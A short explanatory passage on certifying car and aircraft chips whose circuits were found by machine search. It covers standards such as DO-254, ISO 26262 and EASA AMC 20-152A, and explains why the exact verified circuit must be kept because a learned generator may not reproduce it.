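Google's TPUs and Nvidia's Hopper, the best-known chips with machine-made layouts or circuits, are data-centre products. It isn't clear whether any chip certified for a car or an aircraft contains an unconventional circuit found by machine search. Success in a data centre would be limited evidence that such a circuit is suitable for a car or an aircraft, because an operator can restart a failed training job, but a car may have to keep steering after a fault.

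The tool rules above are older than today's AI design systems. DO-254 dates from 2000, and ISO 26262's rating scheme was already in its 2011 edition. Teams can still apply the rules to a learned generator, because they mainly concern the harm an error could cause and the chance of catching it. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) allows a company to propose another method if it provides equivalent safety and the European regulator approves it. A company with an unusual tool should agree on the evidence with its assessor before it designs the chip.

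The company should also save the exact circuit it checked. A learned system may produce a different circuit the next time it runs, as AlphaChip sometimes did even with the same settings. The proof, test coverage and fault simulations apply only to the circuit the company checked, so a regenerated version needs all three again.
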